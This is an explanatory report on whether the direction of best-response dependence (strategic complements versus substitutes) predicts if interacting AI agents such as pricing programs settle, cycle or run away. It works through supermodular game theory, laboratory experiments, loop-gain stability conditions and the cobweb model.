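# Do strategic complements and substitutes predict whether interacting AI agents are stable?

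## What are strategic complements and substitutes, and what counts as stability?

Economists use the terms strategic complements and strategic substitutes for the two ways one party's best choice can depend on the choices of others. The prices at two neighbouring petrol stations are strategic complements if each station does best to raise its price when the other does. Farmers' wheat acreages are strategic substitutes if each farmer does best to plant less when the others plant more. The distinction comes from the study of rival firms, but it applies to anything that chooses actions and gains or loses by them, including software.

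Programs now set prices, trade shares and bid for advertising space, often against other programs. Testing one of them alone reveals little about a market full of them, because each one's action changes what the others ought to do. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) treats the core issue for such markets as whether many agents together produce stable and predictable outcomes, however well each performs alone. One shortcut is to look only at the direction of the dependence between agents, which can be written as a single plus or minus sign and often worked out before any agent has acted. If that sign predicted whether the agents settle, cycle or push each other to extremes, a regulator could use it to anticipate how a market would behave.

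### Best responses and their slope

An agent's best response is the action that serves it best, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions in which each is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing its own action alone. Actions are strategic complements if a graph of an agent's best response against the others' action slopes up, and strategic substitutes if it slopes down.

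The terms come from *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a 1983 working paper by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer that was published in a journal in 1985. The paper distinguishes the two by whether more aggressive play by one firm, meaning a lower price or a higher output, raises or lowers its competitors' marginal profitability, which is the extra profit a competitor would get from acting slightly more aggressively itself.

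Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, express the same idea in calculus. Let V(x, y) be an agent's payoff when it chooses x and everyone else chooses y. At the best response, a small change in x brings no gain, so the derivative V1 is zero. The gain from raising x changes at the rate V12, the cross-derivative, as y rises, and at the rate V11 as x rises. To keep V1 at zero as y rises, x has to change by −V12/V11 for each unit of y, which is the slope of the best response. Since V11 is negative around a maximum, the slope has the same sign as V12. A supermodular game is one in which each agent's gain from a higher action grows as the others' actions rise, and such games have their own theory.

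### One market, two signs

Suppose two firms sell similar products. Firm 1 sells q1 = 12 − 2p1 + p2 units, where p1 is its own price and p2 is its rival's. Firm 2 sells q2 = 12 − 2p2 + p1 units, and neither firm has production costs.

If the firms choose prices, firm 1's profit is p1(12 − 2p1 + p2). Setting its derivative to zero gives 12 − 4p1 + p2 = 0, or p1 = 3 + p2/4. If they instead choose how much to produce, prices adjust until everything sells. Solving the two demand equations for firm 1's price gives p1 = 12 − (2q1 + q2)/3, and the output that maximises firm 1's profit is q1 = 9 − q2/4.

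| | Firms choose prices | Firms choose quantities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V12 | +1 | −1/3 |
| V11 | −4 | −4/3 |
| Firm 1's best response | 3 + p2/4 | 9 − q2/4 |
| Equilibrium price | 4 | 4.80 |
| Equilibrium output per firm | 8 | 7.2 |
| Profit per firm | 32 | 34.56 |

The buyers, products and costs are the same in both columns, yet prices are complements and quantities are substitutes. The sign therefore depends on both the market and what the firms choose, so we can't say whether firms in an industry are strategic complements without knowing what their software controls.

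Whether firms set prices or quantities also affects where the market ends up. Price-setting gives the lower price here, and Toxvaerd (2022), in *Duopoly Competition with Differentiated Products*, notes that it always does in this kind of model. Singh and Vives (1984), in *Price and Quantity Competition in a Differentiated Duopoly*, showed that when buyers see the goods as substitutes, each firm would rather commit to a quantity than to a price. Timing also matters. Kreps and Scheinkman, in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, analysed firms that produce first and then compete on price once everyone can see the output. Under mild assumptions about demand, the result is the same as when firms set quantities.

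Price competition and quantity competition can each involve either strategic complements or strategic substitutes, as Bulow and colleagues warned from the start. One of their examples is quantity competition when demand has constant elasticity (a 1% rise in price always cuts sales by the same percentage). In a simple case, buyers spend exactly 100 in total whatever the price, so the price is 100/(q1 + q2), and each unit costs 1 to make. Firm 1's best response is then 10√q2 − q2, which is 16 when q2 is 4, 24 when q2 is 16, 25 when q2 is 25, and 16 again when q2 is 64. Within this one market, outputs are complements when the rival produces less than 25 and substitutes when it produces more.

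Strategic complementarity also varies among real firms. *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024), a survey of the theory, reports a study of Belgian manufacturers in which large firms' prices were strong complements to their rivals' prices, while small firms' prices showed no complementarity.

### Things easily mistaken for the sign

In the ordinary sense, two goods are substitutes if a customer who finds one too expensive switches to the other. The goods in the market above are substitutes in this sense whether the firms choose prices or quantities. If demand changes to q1 = 12 − 2p1 − p2, the goods become complements for buyers, like printers and ink. The best responses become 3 − p2/4 in prices and 3 + q2/4 in quantities, so prices are now strategic substitutes and quantities are strategic complements.

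Whether agents' interests are opposed also doesn't determine whether their actions are complements or substitutes. Two programs that share two servers both gain if they use different ones, so their interests coincide perfectly. But the more one loads the first server, the less the other should, which makes their loads on it strategic substitutes. Rival sellers' prices are strategic complements, even though the sellers compete for the same customers.

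Whether an action helps or harms others is separate from whether it is a strategic complement or substitute. Cooper and John take care to distinguish the effect of others' actions on an agent's payoff, which they call a spillover (the derivative V2), from the effect on its best response (V12). In the two-firm market, a rival's higher price helps a firm and is a complement, while a rival's higher output hurts it and is a substitute. In other settings, harmful actions can be complements and helpful ones substitutes. When investors pull out of a fund whose assets are hard to sell, those who stay bear the cost and have more reason to leave, so withdrawals are harmful but are complements. When neighbours pay more towards a shared flood wall, a householder benefits and can pay less, so contributions are helpful but are substitutes.

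Whether a game has complements or substitutes can also depend on how actions are measured. Suppose firm 2 in the quantity-setting market reports its idle capacity out of 12 units, z2 = 12 − q2, instead of its output. The best responses become q1 = 6 + z2/4 and z2 = 3 + q1/4. Both slope upwards, so a game of substitutes has become one of complements, although neither firm behaves differently. Neary (2026) showed in *When are complements and substitutes dual?* that this relabelling works if and only if the agents fall into two groups with all the links running between the groups, as between buyers and sellers. It fails for three firms that all compete with one another, because at least two of them must report the same measure, either output or idle capacity, and those two still face substitutes.

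Vives and Vravosinos show that a researcher who can order each agent's actions after seeing the equilibria can turn most games into games of complements. Complementarity in this loose sense predicts very little. The distinction between complements and substitutes can be a serious predictor only if all agents' actions are on one common scale that the analyst fixes in advance. This is easy when many similar agents all set prices or all choose loads, but if two agents have different jobs, whether their actions count as complements or substitutes may be mostly a convention.

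### Forecasts and feedback

In some markets the agents' only action is a forecast, and the forecasts move the price. Hommes (2013), in *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity*, sets out two pricing rules from a laboratory experiment:

- positive feedback: price = 60 + (20/21)(average forecast − 60)
- negative feedback: price = 60 − (20/21)(average forecast − 60)

Each rule also adds a little random noise. If the average forecast is 81, the price comes out near 80 under positive feedback and near 40 under negative feedback. To be accurate, a forecaster should therefore raise their forecast when others raise theirs under positive feedback, and lower it under negative feedback. *Individual expectations, limited rationality and aggregate outcomes* (Bao, Hommes and colleagues, 2012) equates positive feedback with strategic complements and negative feedback with strategic substitutes.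 Hommes's real-world example of positive feedback is share markets, where optimists buy and push the price up. His example of negative feedback is pig farming, where farmers who expect a high price breed more pigs and push the price down.

The two rules make an unusually clean test because they have the same resting price (60) and the same strength of feedback, and differ only in the feedback's sign. The loop gain captures both strength and sign by measuring how far, and in which direction, everyone's best response moves when everyone's action rises by one unit. It is about +20/21 or −20/21 in the forecasting markets and +1/4 or −1/4 in the two-firm market.

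### Settling, cycling and running away

A Nash equilibrium is a point where agents could settle, but they may not reach it. Suppose both firms in the price-setting market start at 8 and each round choose the best response to the other's last price. They move to 5, then 4.25, then 4.06, approaching 4 from above. If both firms in the quantity-setting market start at 11.2, they move to 6.2, then 7.45, then 7.14, alternating around 7.2 in shrinking steps. Both paths are stable, meaning that they settle at a point. With slopes this shallow, the sign of the slope affects only how the firms approach equilibrium. The size of the slope matters too. Cooper and John note that an equilibrium where the slope exceeds one is locally unstable, so a small push away from it grows.

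A cycling path repeats or wanders without ever settling. Neary's paper gives an example in which three agents are arranged in a ring, each has two possible actions, and each does best by doing the opposite of the agent before it. With only two actions, the three agents cannot all differ from their predecessors, so at least one always wants to switch. If they switch one at a time, the incentive to switch keeps passing around the ring forever.

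A runaway path keeps moving further in one direction. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a broad review of how groups of AI agents can fail, gives the 2010 flash crash as its example of destabilising feedback. In that crash, trading algorithms fell into a loop that none of their makers expected. The review divides behaviours more finely than these three categories do, into fixed points, limit cycles, chaos, and mixtures that come and go. Limit cycles and chaos can both be called "cycling", since both are ways of failing to settle.

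With noise, a path never stops moving completely, so it counts as stable if it stays within a narrow band. Real runaways hit limits, since a price cannot keep falling below zero and a fund has only so many investors to lose. A path that heads for such a limit and stops there is still a runaway. Agents also differ in adjustment speed, which is the share of the gap to its best response that an agent closes in one step. Slow agents can look settled while they are still adjusting, so they need to be watched for long enough to tell the difference.

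None of these labels implies that an outcome is good or bad. If both firms in the example hold their price at 6, each earns 36, more than in either equilibrium. A firm that cut its price to 4.50 would earn 40.50 that round, so 6 is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. Still, two programs that kept their prices at 6 for a year would be stable, and their customers would pay 50% more than at the price-setting equilibrium. Cooper and John make the same point about whole economies, which can get stuck at a low level of activity even though a better equilibrium exists.

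Studies of LLM agents, whose decisions come from a large language model, have to measure stability and payoffs separately. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) found that pairs of agents switched actions less when they could exchange messages. Less switching alone did not show whether the agents had settled on a good outcome, so the paper also measured payoffs, which were higher with messages by 0.4 to 1.0 points per agent per round.

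### The hypothesis

Earlier research on human irrationality also suggested that the sign might matter more than the participants. Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, argued that under complements a few irrational people can pull a whole market away from the rational prediction, while under substitutes a few rational people can be enough to restore it. The two-firm market shows why. If one firm mistakenly charges 8 instead of 4, the other's best response is to raise its own price to 5, which amplifies the error by moving the average price from 6 to 6.5. If one firm mistakenly produces 11.2 instead of 7.2, the other's best response is to cut its own output to 6.2, which offsets part of the error by moving average output from 9.2 to 8.7.

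For AI agents the claim needs two more terms. The environment is the rules, payoffs, capacities and number of participants that the agents face. Agent design is everything about the agents themselves: the model, the prompt, the memory, the adjustment speed, and the learning rule, such as Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns in each situation. The hypothesis is then:

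Across environments, the sign of the best-response slope predicts whether the agents' path is stable, cycling or runaway. Changing the sign alters the path more than changing the agents within an environment does.

The prediction must also specify whether complements or substitutes are more stable, and existing results conflict. The theory of supermodular games gives stronger guarantees of settling for complements. But in laboratory experiments reported in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009) found that prices converged quickly under negative feedback (substitutes) and fluctuated under positive feedback (complements). If which one is more stable varies between environments and nobody can tell beforehand which it will be, knowing whether actions are complements or substitutes does little to predict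 stability, even if switching from one to the other always has some effect.

The best evidence would come from running the same agents under positive and negative feedback of equal strength, and then running different agents under feedback of the same sign. The results would support the hypothesis if the path changed with the sign but not with the agents. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) provides a little of this evidence, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 followed price trends under positive feedback but not under negative feedback.

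The hypothesis fails if swapping the agents makes a stable market cycle while the sign stays the same. Fehr and Tyran's argument gives some reason to expect this under complements, where the errors of a few agents spread, so the second half of the hypothesis could hold for substitutes and fail for complements. Some swaps don't test the hypothesis, however. A program that always charges 4 is stable in any environment because it does not respond to the others. The hypothesis is only interesting for agents that respond at least roughly to their incentives.

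*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) supports a rival view, that stability depends mainly on the agents. It studied language models that choose which groups to join, and concluded that stability depends mainly on whether an agent gives the same answer when asked the same question twice. On this view, an agent with consistently poor judgement harms stability less than one with excellent judgement but erratic choices. Consistency is a property of agent design. If it also determined the path of agents' choices in both markets with strategic complements and markets with substitutes, the hypothesis would be in doubt.

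*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) provides little evidence for or against the hypothesis, because its scores measure payoffs rather than stability and its networks did not differ in strategic sign. Groups of agents connected in various networks searched for the best spot on a landscape. The kind of agent affected scores far more than the network did, with one language-model variant scoring 93 to 97 and the default version 84 to 91.

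## What does the theory of supermodular games guarantee?

The best theoretical reason to expect stability under strategic complements is a theorem about supermodular games. Under this theorem, almost any agents that learn sensibly from recent play end up between the game's smallest and largest equilibria, wherever they start. If the game has only one equilibrium, they converge to it.

### Increasing differences

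A supermodular game has increasing differences, which means that the gain from switching to a higher action never shrinks when other players raise theirs. In the example of the two firms that set prices, a firm whose rival charges p earns 18 + 3p by charging 3 and 16 + 4p by charging 4. The gain from charging 4 instead of 3 is p − 2, which rises from −2 when the rival charges 0 to 8 when the rival charges 10.

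With increasing differences, a best response cannot fall when the others' actions rise. When the rival charges 4, a firm's best price is 4, so 4 earns more than any lower price. If the rival raises its price to 8, the advantage of 4 over each lower price cannot shrink, so the firm's best price cannot fall below 4, and here it rises to 5. This argument needs no calculus, so it also works for prices in whole cents or for yes-or-no choices. If an agent sets several things at once, such as a price and an advertising budget, the argument also requires that raising one does not make it less worthwhile to raise another.

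Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, point out that their results depend only on which of two payoffs is larger, so the results also hold for games where only a rescaled version of the payoffs has increasing differences. In many markets, the logarithms of profits have increasing differences even though the profits themselves do not. One example is price competition under logit demand, a standard model of how buyers choose among similar products. The results also cover some models of bank runs, arms races and the adoption of new technology.

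### Closing in from both ends

Donald Topkis introduced supermodular games in 1979 and showed that they have a smallest and a largest Nash equilibrium. Vives (1990), in *Nash equilibrium with strategic complementarities*, found that in some of these games the equilibria form a complete lattice, which means that any group of equilibria has a lowest equilibrium at or above all of them and a highest one at or below all of them. Milgrom and Roberts added the result about learning.

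The price-setting market shows how the proof works. Each firm's best response is 3 + p/4, and suppose prices must lie between 0 and 10. The best response to a price of 0 is 3, and the best response to 10 is 5.5. Charging less than 3 is therefore a mistake whatever the rival does, because 3 would earn more, and charging more than 5.5 is a mistake for the same reason. Once both firms avoid these prices, the rival's price is at least 3 and at most 5.5, which rules out more prices:

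| Round of elimination | Lowest price left | Highest price left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 4.38 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 4.09 |

Both ends close in on 4, the only equilibrium.

In any supermodular game, the lower end of the remaining range can only rise and the upper end can only fall, so each approaches a limit. Each limit must be an equilibrium, because if an agent could gain by moving away from it, the agent could also have gained by moving away from a nearby point in the sequence. But every point in the sequence is a best response to the one before. Elimination never removes an equilibrium, so the two limits are the smallest and largest equilibria.

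### Which agents are adaptive?

Milgrom and Roberts call agents adaptive if their choices eventually stay within bounds set by past play. For any starting date, these bounds depend on the smallest range that contains everything the agents have played since then. An action is justifiable if no other action would have done better against every combination of the others' actions within that range. The agents are adaptive if, for every starting date, there is a later date after which all their choices lie between their lowest and highest justifiable actions.

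Suppose the two firms have charged between 3 and 8 since January. The justifiable prices run from 3.75 (the best response to 3) to 5 (the best response to 8). Adaptive firms must eventually keep their prices within this range, with no limit on how long they take to start. They can also respond to combinations of prices that were never charged together.

The proof about learning applies the elimination argument step by step over time. Prices start between 0 and 10, so adaptive firms eventually keep their prices between 3 and 5.5. Once all recent prices lie in that narrower range, the firms eventually keep them between 3.75 and 4.38.

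Many learning rules fit this definition, including responding to the others' last action, Bayesian learning, and fictitious play, in which an agent responds as if the others will repeat each action as often as they have in the past. The agents don't have to use the same rule. Suppose both firms start at a price of 10, and firm 1 responds to firm 2's last price while firm 2 responds to the average of all firm 1's past prices. By round 10 they charge 4.07 and 4.24. Both prices are converging to 4, but firm 2's is slower because the average it responds to always includes firm 1's opening price of 10.

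Agents also don't need to know the others' payoffs, or even how many others there are. Milgrom and Roberts note that it is enough to try out actions and choose whichever has done best on average. If such agents keep experimenting, their experiments sometimes fall outside the bounds, but in a game with finitely many actions their other choices almost surely end up inside.

In other games the learning rule can matter a lot. Fictitious play always converges when two players with finitely many actions have exactly opposed interests, but Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that it can cycle forever when their interests are only partly opposed. In a supermodular game with one equilibrium, all adaptive rules converge to that equilibrium. This is the strongest theoretical support for the hypothesis that the environment matters more than agent design. A regulator that knew a pricing market was supermodular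 with a single equilibrium could predict the final price without inspecting the firms' software, provided the software was adaptive.

### Agents outside the definition

Some agents forecast by extending a trend beyond recent values. Suppose both firms expect the next price to be the last price plus five times its latest change, kept between 0 and 10, and choose the best response to that forecast. If the price has just risen from 4 to 5, they expect 10 and charge 5.50. Their prices soon repeat in a cycle of seven: 3, 3, 3.75, 4.88, 5.50, 5.16 and 3.86. The market still has strategic complements and one equilibrium, so the cycle comes from the design of the agents. These firms are not adaptive, because after prices between 3 and 5.50 the justifiable range is only 3.75 to 4.38, and they keep charging prices outside it.

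Five times is an extreme amount of extrapolation, and small disturbances would die out if these firms added less than four times the latest change. But this limit is one divided by the slope of the best response, so it varies between markets. In the forecasting market with positive feedback, the slope is 20/21, so adding more than 1.05 times the latest change prevents the market from settling. The language models that followed trends in that kind of market could therefore be on either side of the limit.

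The theorem also doesn't cover agents that reward or punish past actions. Suppose two programs hold their price at 6 because each would answer a price cut with a price war. Once all recent prices are 6, the only justifiable price is 4.50. The programs still charge 6, which is sensible given the threat but not adaptive, because the definition is based only on the current round's payoff. Pricing programs that learn to punish can therefore be stable at a price that the theorem excludes. Milgrom and Roberts avoid this complication in their multi-period example, an arms race, by having each country fix its whole plan in advance, so that neither can react to the other.

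### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not guarantee a single equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that the smallest and largest equilibria can be the bottom and top of the permitted range, in which case the theorem rules out nothing. Suppose two agents each choose a number from 0 to 10, and each agent's best response is twice the other's number minus 5, or the nearest limit if that falls outside the range. There are equilibria at 0, 5 and 10. If both agents start at 5.1 and keep responding to each other, they move to 5.2, 5.4, 5.8, 6.6, 8.2 and then 10. If they start at 4.9, they go down to 0.

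Both paths are runaways in this report's terms, but in the theory they count as convergence to an equilibrium, because the theorem assumes a bounded range and the agents stop at its edge. The limit of 10 might be a price cap or the total amount that investors can withdraw. If someone raised it to 100, the first path would continue to 100. Runaways, the worst kind of instability, can therefore occur with strategic complements, and the theorem is reassuring only when the smallest and largest equilibria are close together.

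Several common pricing models have only one equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts prove this for linear and logit demand, where a firm's incentive to raise its price depends more on its own price than on all its rivals' prices combined. In the two-firm market, a firm's gain from a small price increase falls by 4 for each unit that its own price goes up, and rises by 1 for each unit that its rival's price goes up. If there were a low and a high equilibrium, take the firm whose price differs most between them, and call that difference d. Its rival's price is at most d higher in the high equilibrium, so the firm's gain from a further increase is at least 3d lower there. But that gain must be zero in both equilibria, so there cannot be two.

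The theorem also doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium. If every agent benefits when the others raise their actions, the largest equilibrium is the best for all of them and the smallest is the worst, but agents that start with low actions can settle at the smallest equilibrium. This can happen even when the agents have identical goals. Milgrom and Roberts describe a team of managers who each control part of a firm and all want to maximise its profit. Adaptive managers reach the firm's best plan without explicit coordination if there is only one equilibrium, but they can get stuck at a worse equilibrium if there are several.

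The theory also doesn't guarantee fast convergence. In the two-firm market, the gap to equilibrium shrinks by three quarters each round, so prices that start anywhere between 0 and 10 get within a cent of 4 in five rounds. But *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) shows that if there are d actions to set, each with N levels, repeated best responses starting from the lowest levels can take (N − 1)d steps. For two prices between 0 and 10 in whole cents, that is 2,000 steps. If prices can take any value, there is no general limit on the number of steps needed to get close to equilibrium.

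A central operator who can ask for agents' best responses to any combination of actions may find an equilibrium faster, but this also gets harder as agents are added. According to *Bootstrapping Classical and Quantum Query Lower Bounds for Finding Tarski Fixed Points* (2026), the number of queries needed by a search that repeatedly halves the range grows exponentially with the number of dimensions (the number of agents, if each sets one action). The proven minimum number of queries for randomised methods grows slightly more slowly than linearly with the number of dimensions.

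Even when there are several equilibria, the theory predicts which way the agents will move after some changes in the environment. Vives and Vravosinos explain that if a change makes higher actions more attractive, the smallest and largest equilibria rise or stay the same, and adaptive agents that start from an old equilibrium move to one at least as high. For example, if firm 1's production cost rises from 0 to 1, its price rises from 4 to 4.53 and firm 2's rises to 4.13, although firm 2's costs haven't changed.

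### Which equilibria can agents reach?

When a game has several equilibria, the starting point limits which ones the agents can reach. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (Neary, 2026) shows how to calculate the lowest and highest of these when each agent has two actions, low and high, and always has a unique best response. If agents first make only the switches from high to low that are best responses, until none remain, and then do the same with switches from low to high, they arrive at the lowest equilibrium they can reach from that starting point by revising one at a time. Switching up first and then down leads to the highest. As agents respond to one another, in any order or all at once, the range between these two equilibria can shrink but never widen.

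Neary's example has six agents in a network, each of which adopts a convention if more than 60% of its neighbours use it. Agent 2 is linked to agents 3, 4 and 6, agent 4 is also linked to 5, and agent 6 is also linked to 1. There are four equilibria: nobody uses the convention, everybody does, only agents 2, 3, 4 and 5 do, or only agents 1, 2, 3 and 6 do.

Suppose agents 2, 4, 5 and 6 use the convention at first. If agent 1 revises first, it adopts the convention because its only neighbour uses it, and eventually everybody does. If agent 6 revises first, it drops the convention because only one of its two neighbours uses it, and universal adoption is no longer possible. If agent 3 revises next, agents 2, 3, 4 and 5 end up using the convention. If agent 2 revises next instead, everybody eventually drops it. The fourth equilibrium lies between the lowest and highest reachable ones, but no order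 of revisions leads to it.

The agents may also never settle. If all six revise at once from the same start, agents 2, 3, 4 and 5 soon use the convention permanently, but agents 1 and 6 alternate forever, with one using it while the other doesn't. When only one of them uses it, both prefer to switch. So a game of strategic complements with several equilibria can cycle even when the agents are adaptive, and changing only the timing of their moves can determine whether they settle or cycle.

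Revising one at a time is safer. Neary shows that from any starting point, some sequence of at most two moves per agent leads to an equilibrium, so agents that revise in random order will eventually follow such a sequence and settle. The ring of three agents that each want to differ from the one before can't settle, because it has no equilibrium. Neary's findings extend to games with more than two actions if the actions are ordered and best responses are unique, except for one result that relies on there being only two actions.

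### Substitutes with two agents and with three

Reversing one agent's scale turns a two-agent game of substitutes into one of complements, so the whole theory also applies to the two quantity-setting firms. With firm 2's scale reversed, the lowest point has firm 1 producing nothing and firm 2 producing its maximum of 12. Repeated best responses from there take the two outputs to 6 and 9, then 6.75 and 7.5, then 7.13 and 7.31. Starting from the opposite corner gives the same numbers with the firms swapped, and both paths converge to 7.2 each.

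The reversal also changes what the smallest and largest equilibria mean. In each, one firm now produces a lot and the other little, and the best equilibrium for one firm is the worst for the other. James Cox and Mark Walker published an experiment in 1998 in which people played two-firm quantity games of this kind. When the game had a stable interior equilibrium, they learned to play it within a few rounds. When the interior equilibrium was unstable and there were two more at the edges, they played none of the three.

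With three firms that all compete with one another, the reversal fails because two of them always share a scale. Elimination can then fail to single out the equilibrium. Suppose three firms can each produce up to 12 units, and each does best to produce 12 minus half the others' combined output. The only equilibrium is 6 units each. But a firm should produce 12 if the others produce nothing, and nothing if they produce 12 each. Every output from 0 to 12 is therefore a best response to some combination of the others' outputs, so elimination never removes any of them. A single equilibrium is enough to guarantee that adaptive agents reach it under complements, but not under substitutes with three or more agents.

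### A laboratory test

The theory does not cover games that are almost supermodular, and it does not show whether people learn the way it assumes. Chen and Gazzale (2004), in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?*, tested both by varying how supermodular a game was while keeping its equilibrium the same.

In their game, player 1's production harms player 2. Each announces a price per unit between 0 and 40. Player 2's announcement sets the tax that player 1 pays, and player 1's announcement sets the compensation that player 2 receives. Player 1 then decides how much to produce. Both players pay a penalty if their announcements differ, equal to the squared difference multiplied by α for player 1 and by β for player 2. In equilibrium both announce 16, whatever the values of α and β.

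Player 1's best response is always to match player 2's announcement. Player 2's best response to an announcement of p is 24 − p/2 when β is 0, 16 for every p when β is 20, and 12 + p/4 when β is 40. The game is supermodular when β is at least 20.

The experiment involved 324 students in 27 sessions of 60 rounds, with new random pairs in every round. The table shows the last 20 rounds of the sessions in which α was 20. Efficiency is the players' joint profit, before taxes and penalties, as a share of the maximum.

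| β | Slope of player 2's best response | Player 1 within 1 of equilibrium | Player 2 within 1 of equilibrium | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.50 | 30% | 30% | 83% |
| 18 | −0.03 | 46% | 61% | 94% |
| 20 | 0 | 48% | 58% | 90% |
| 40 | +0.25 | 44% | 65% | 96% |

Exact equilibrium play was rarer, at 5% to 6% when β was 0 and 22% to 32% when β was 20 or 40. The supermodular games clearly did better than the game with β at 0, but the near-supermodular game, with β at 18, did about as well. Player 2 started a little more slowly in that game and then caught up. Raising β from 20 to 40 made no significant difference to convergence.

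Sixty rounds may be too few to see where play ends up, so Chen and Gazzale also simulated 500 rounds with a learning model fitted to the students' choices. In this model, players keep a running estimate of what each price earns, much as in Q-learning. Play came closer to equilibrium with more rounds, but the games still differed. Player 2 was within 1 of equilibrium 57% of the time when β was 0, and 83% to 93% of the time in the other three games.

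These results support the theory, but they are weaker evidence about the sign than they seem. People converged about equally well with β at 18, where player 2's best response slopes down, and with β at 40, where it slopes up. In all three successful games, player 2's best response is fairly flat, so player 2 can do well without predicting player 1 accurately. The game with β at 0 is also not a game of strategic substitutes, because player 1's best response still slopes up. Reversing one player's scale would not make it one, since that would flip both slopes and leave them opposed.

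A higher β also raises the penalty for mismatched announcements, which might have encouraged people simply to match each other. But Chen and Gazzale found that a model of noisy best responses predicted player 2's choices better than a model of matching. Changing α, the other penalty, had weaker effects. Raising it from 10 to 20 increased the share of player 2s near equilibrium from 20% to 30% when β was 0, but did not significantly change that share when β was 20.

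Groups playing the same game also differed widely. With α and β both at 20, player 2 was near equilibrium 23% of the time in one session and 90% in another, a wider gap than between the averages for any two games in the table. The students had the same instructions and payoffs in both sessions, so the difference must have come from the people and how their play happened to develop.

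## When do strength, numbers and speed matter more than the sign?

In Chen and Gazzale's experiment, the steepness of player 2's best response seemed to matter more than its direction. A short calculation shows that whether agents settle depends on how strong the feedback is and how fast they adjust. The sign mostly determines what happens if they don't settle. Under strategic substitutes they swing back and forth, and under strategic complements they keep moving further in the same direction.

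### The loop gain rule

Suppose many similar agents all act 1 unit above equilibrium. If the loop gain is g, everyone's best response is g units above equilibrium, so each agent is 1 − g units away from its best response. An agent with adjustment speed s closes a share s of that gap, which leaves it 1 − s(1 − g) units above equilibrium. Every later step multiplies the deviation by this same factor.

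The deviation dies out only if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which requires g < 1 and s < 2/(1 − g).

| | Loop gain | Multiplier if s = 1 | Multiplier if s = 0.5 | Path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong complements | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | Runs away at any speed |
| Weak complements | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Settles at any speed |
| Weak substitutes | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | Settles at any speed |
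| Strong substitutes | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.25 | Settles if s is below 0.8, otherwise swings |

Slowing agents down can fix instability under substitutes because the best response is always on the other side of equilibrium from where the agents are. Every agent therefore moves toward equilibrium, and the only risk is overshooting it. Under strong complements, the best response is further from equilibrium than the agents already are, so slowing them down only delays their movement away from it.

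Speed also matters in markets that do settle, where adjusting more slowly delays convergence under complements but can make it much faster under substitutes. In the two forecasting markets, with loop gains of +20/21 and −20/21, forecasters who respond fully need about 14 steps to halve an error. If they close only half the gap each time, halving the error takes 29 steps with positive feedback, while with negative feedback one step removes 98% of it.

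The rule applies only to deviations that all the agents share. Suppose two agents each have a best response with a slope of −1.5, and one is 1 unit above equilibrium while the other is 1 unit below. Their best responses are 1.5 units above and 1.5 units below, respectively, so they move apart until they reach opposite limits, whatever their speed of adjustment. If one agent's scale is reversed, their actions become strong complements. Slowing down reliably stabilizes the agents only if no agent responds too strongly to any single other agent. This condition holds, for example, when a loop gain of −1.5 comes from four agents that each respond to each of the other three with a slope of −0.5.

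### The cobweb model

Farmers have to choose how much to plant before they know the price. In the cobweb model, which *The Cobweb Theorem* (Ezekiel, 1938) set out for English-speaking economists, farmers assume that last year's price will continue. After a high price they plant a large crop, which sells at a low price, so they plant a small crop the next year. The path of prices and quantities looks like a cobweb on a supply and demand diagram.

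Suppose buyers take 120 − 10p units of wheat at a price of p, and farmers who expect a price of p grow 12 + 8p. The equilibrium price is 6. If farmers together grow one extra unit, the price falls by 0.1, which makes them want to grow 0.8 units less. The loop gain is therefore −0.8, the slope of supply divided by the slope of demand. If the price is 7 one year, it is 5.20, 6.64 and 5.49 in the next three years, getting closer to 6 each time.

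Now suppose farmers respond more strongly to price and grow 12p − 12. The equilibrium is the same, but the loop gain is −1.2, and a price of 7 is followed by prices of 4.80, 7.44 and 4.27. The steeper supply curve alone turns a stable market into one with growing swings, because the sign and the way farmers form expectations haven't changed.

A regulator who knew the sign but had only a rough estimate of the slopes could easily misjudge whether a market is stable. *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations* (Poitras, 2023) describes how Henry Moore, a pioneer of econometrics, made this mistake. Moore estimated supply and demand for American potatoes in 1925 and assumed that the market would return to equilibrium. In a later restatement of his estimates, the supply slope is 0.801 and the demand slope is −0.702, which gives a loop gain of −1.14. Umberto Ricci pointed out in 1930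 that such a market would swing ever more widely, and that slightly different estimates would produce a steady cycle or make the swings die out.

Real farm markets fit the model only loosely. Ronald Coase and Ronald Fowler studied British pig farming in 1935 and found that breeders reacted to changes in profitability immediately, without the lag the model assumes. Norman Buchanan objected in 1939 that farmers could not sustain the growing swings, because their losses would exceed their profits. Storage can also reduce price swings, since merchants who hold back part of a large crop keep the price from falling as far.

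### Same market, different forecasts

The model's farmers never learn from their mistakes. Edwin Mills argued in 1961 that otherwise rational people would not keep making forecasts that experience so obviously contradicts. Economists have tried several other assumptions about how farmers forecast, and each amounts to a change in agent design.

Marc Nerlove proposed adaptive expectations in 1958. Farmers move their previous forecast a share β of the way towards the latest price. In Poitras's equation for the resulting price path, the multiplier is 1 − β(1 − g), which is the loop gain rule with β as the adjustment speed. In the wheat market with a loop gain of −1.2, prices settle if β is below 0.91. Moore's potato market would settle if β were below 0.93, so it would stabilise if farmers gave just a tenth of the weight to their old forecast.

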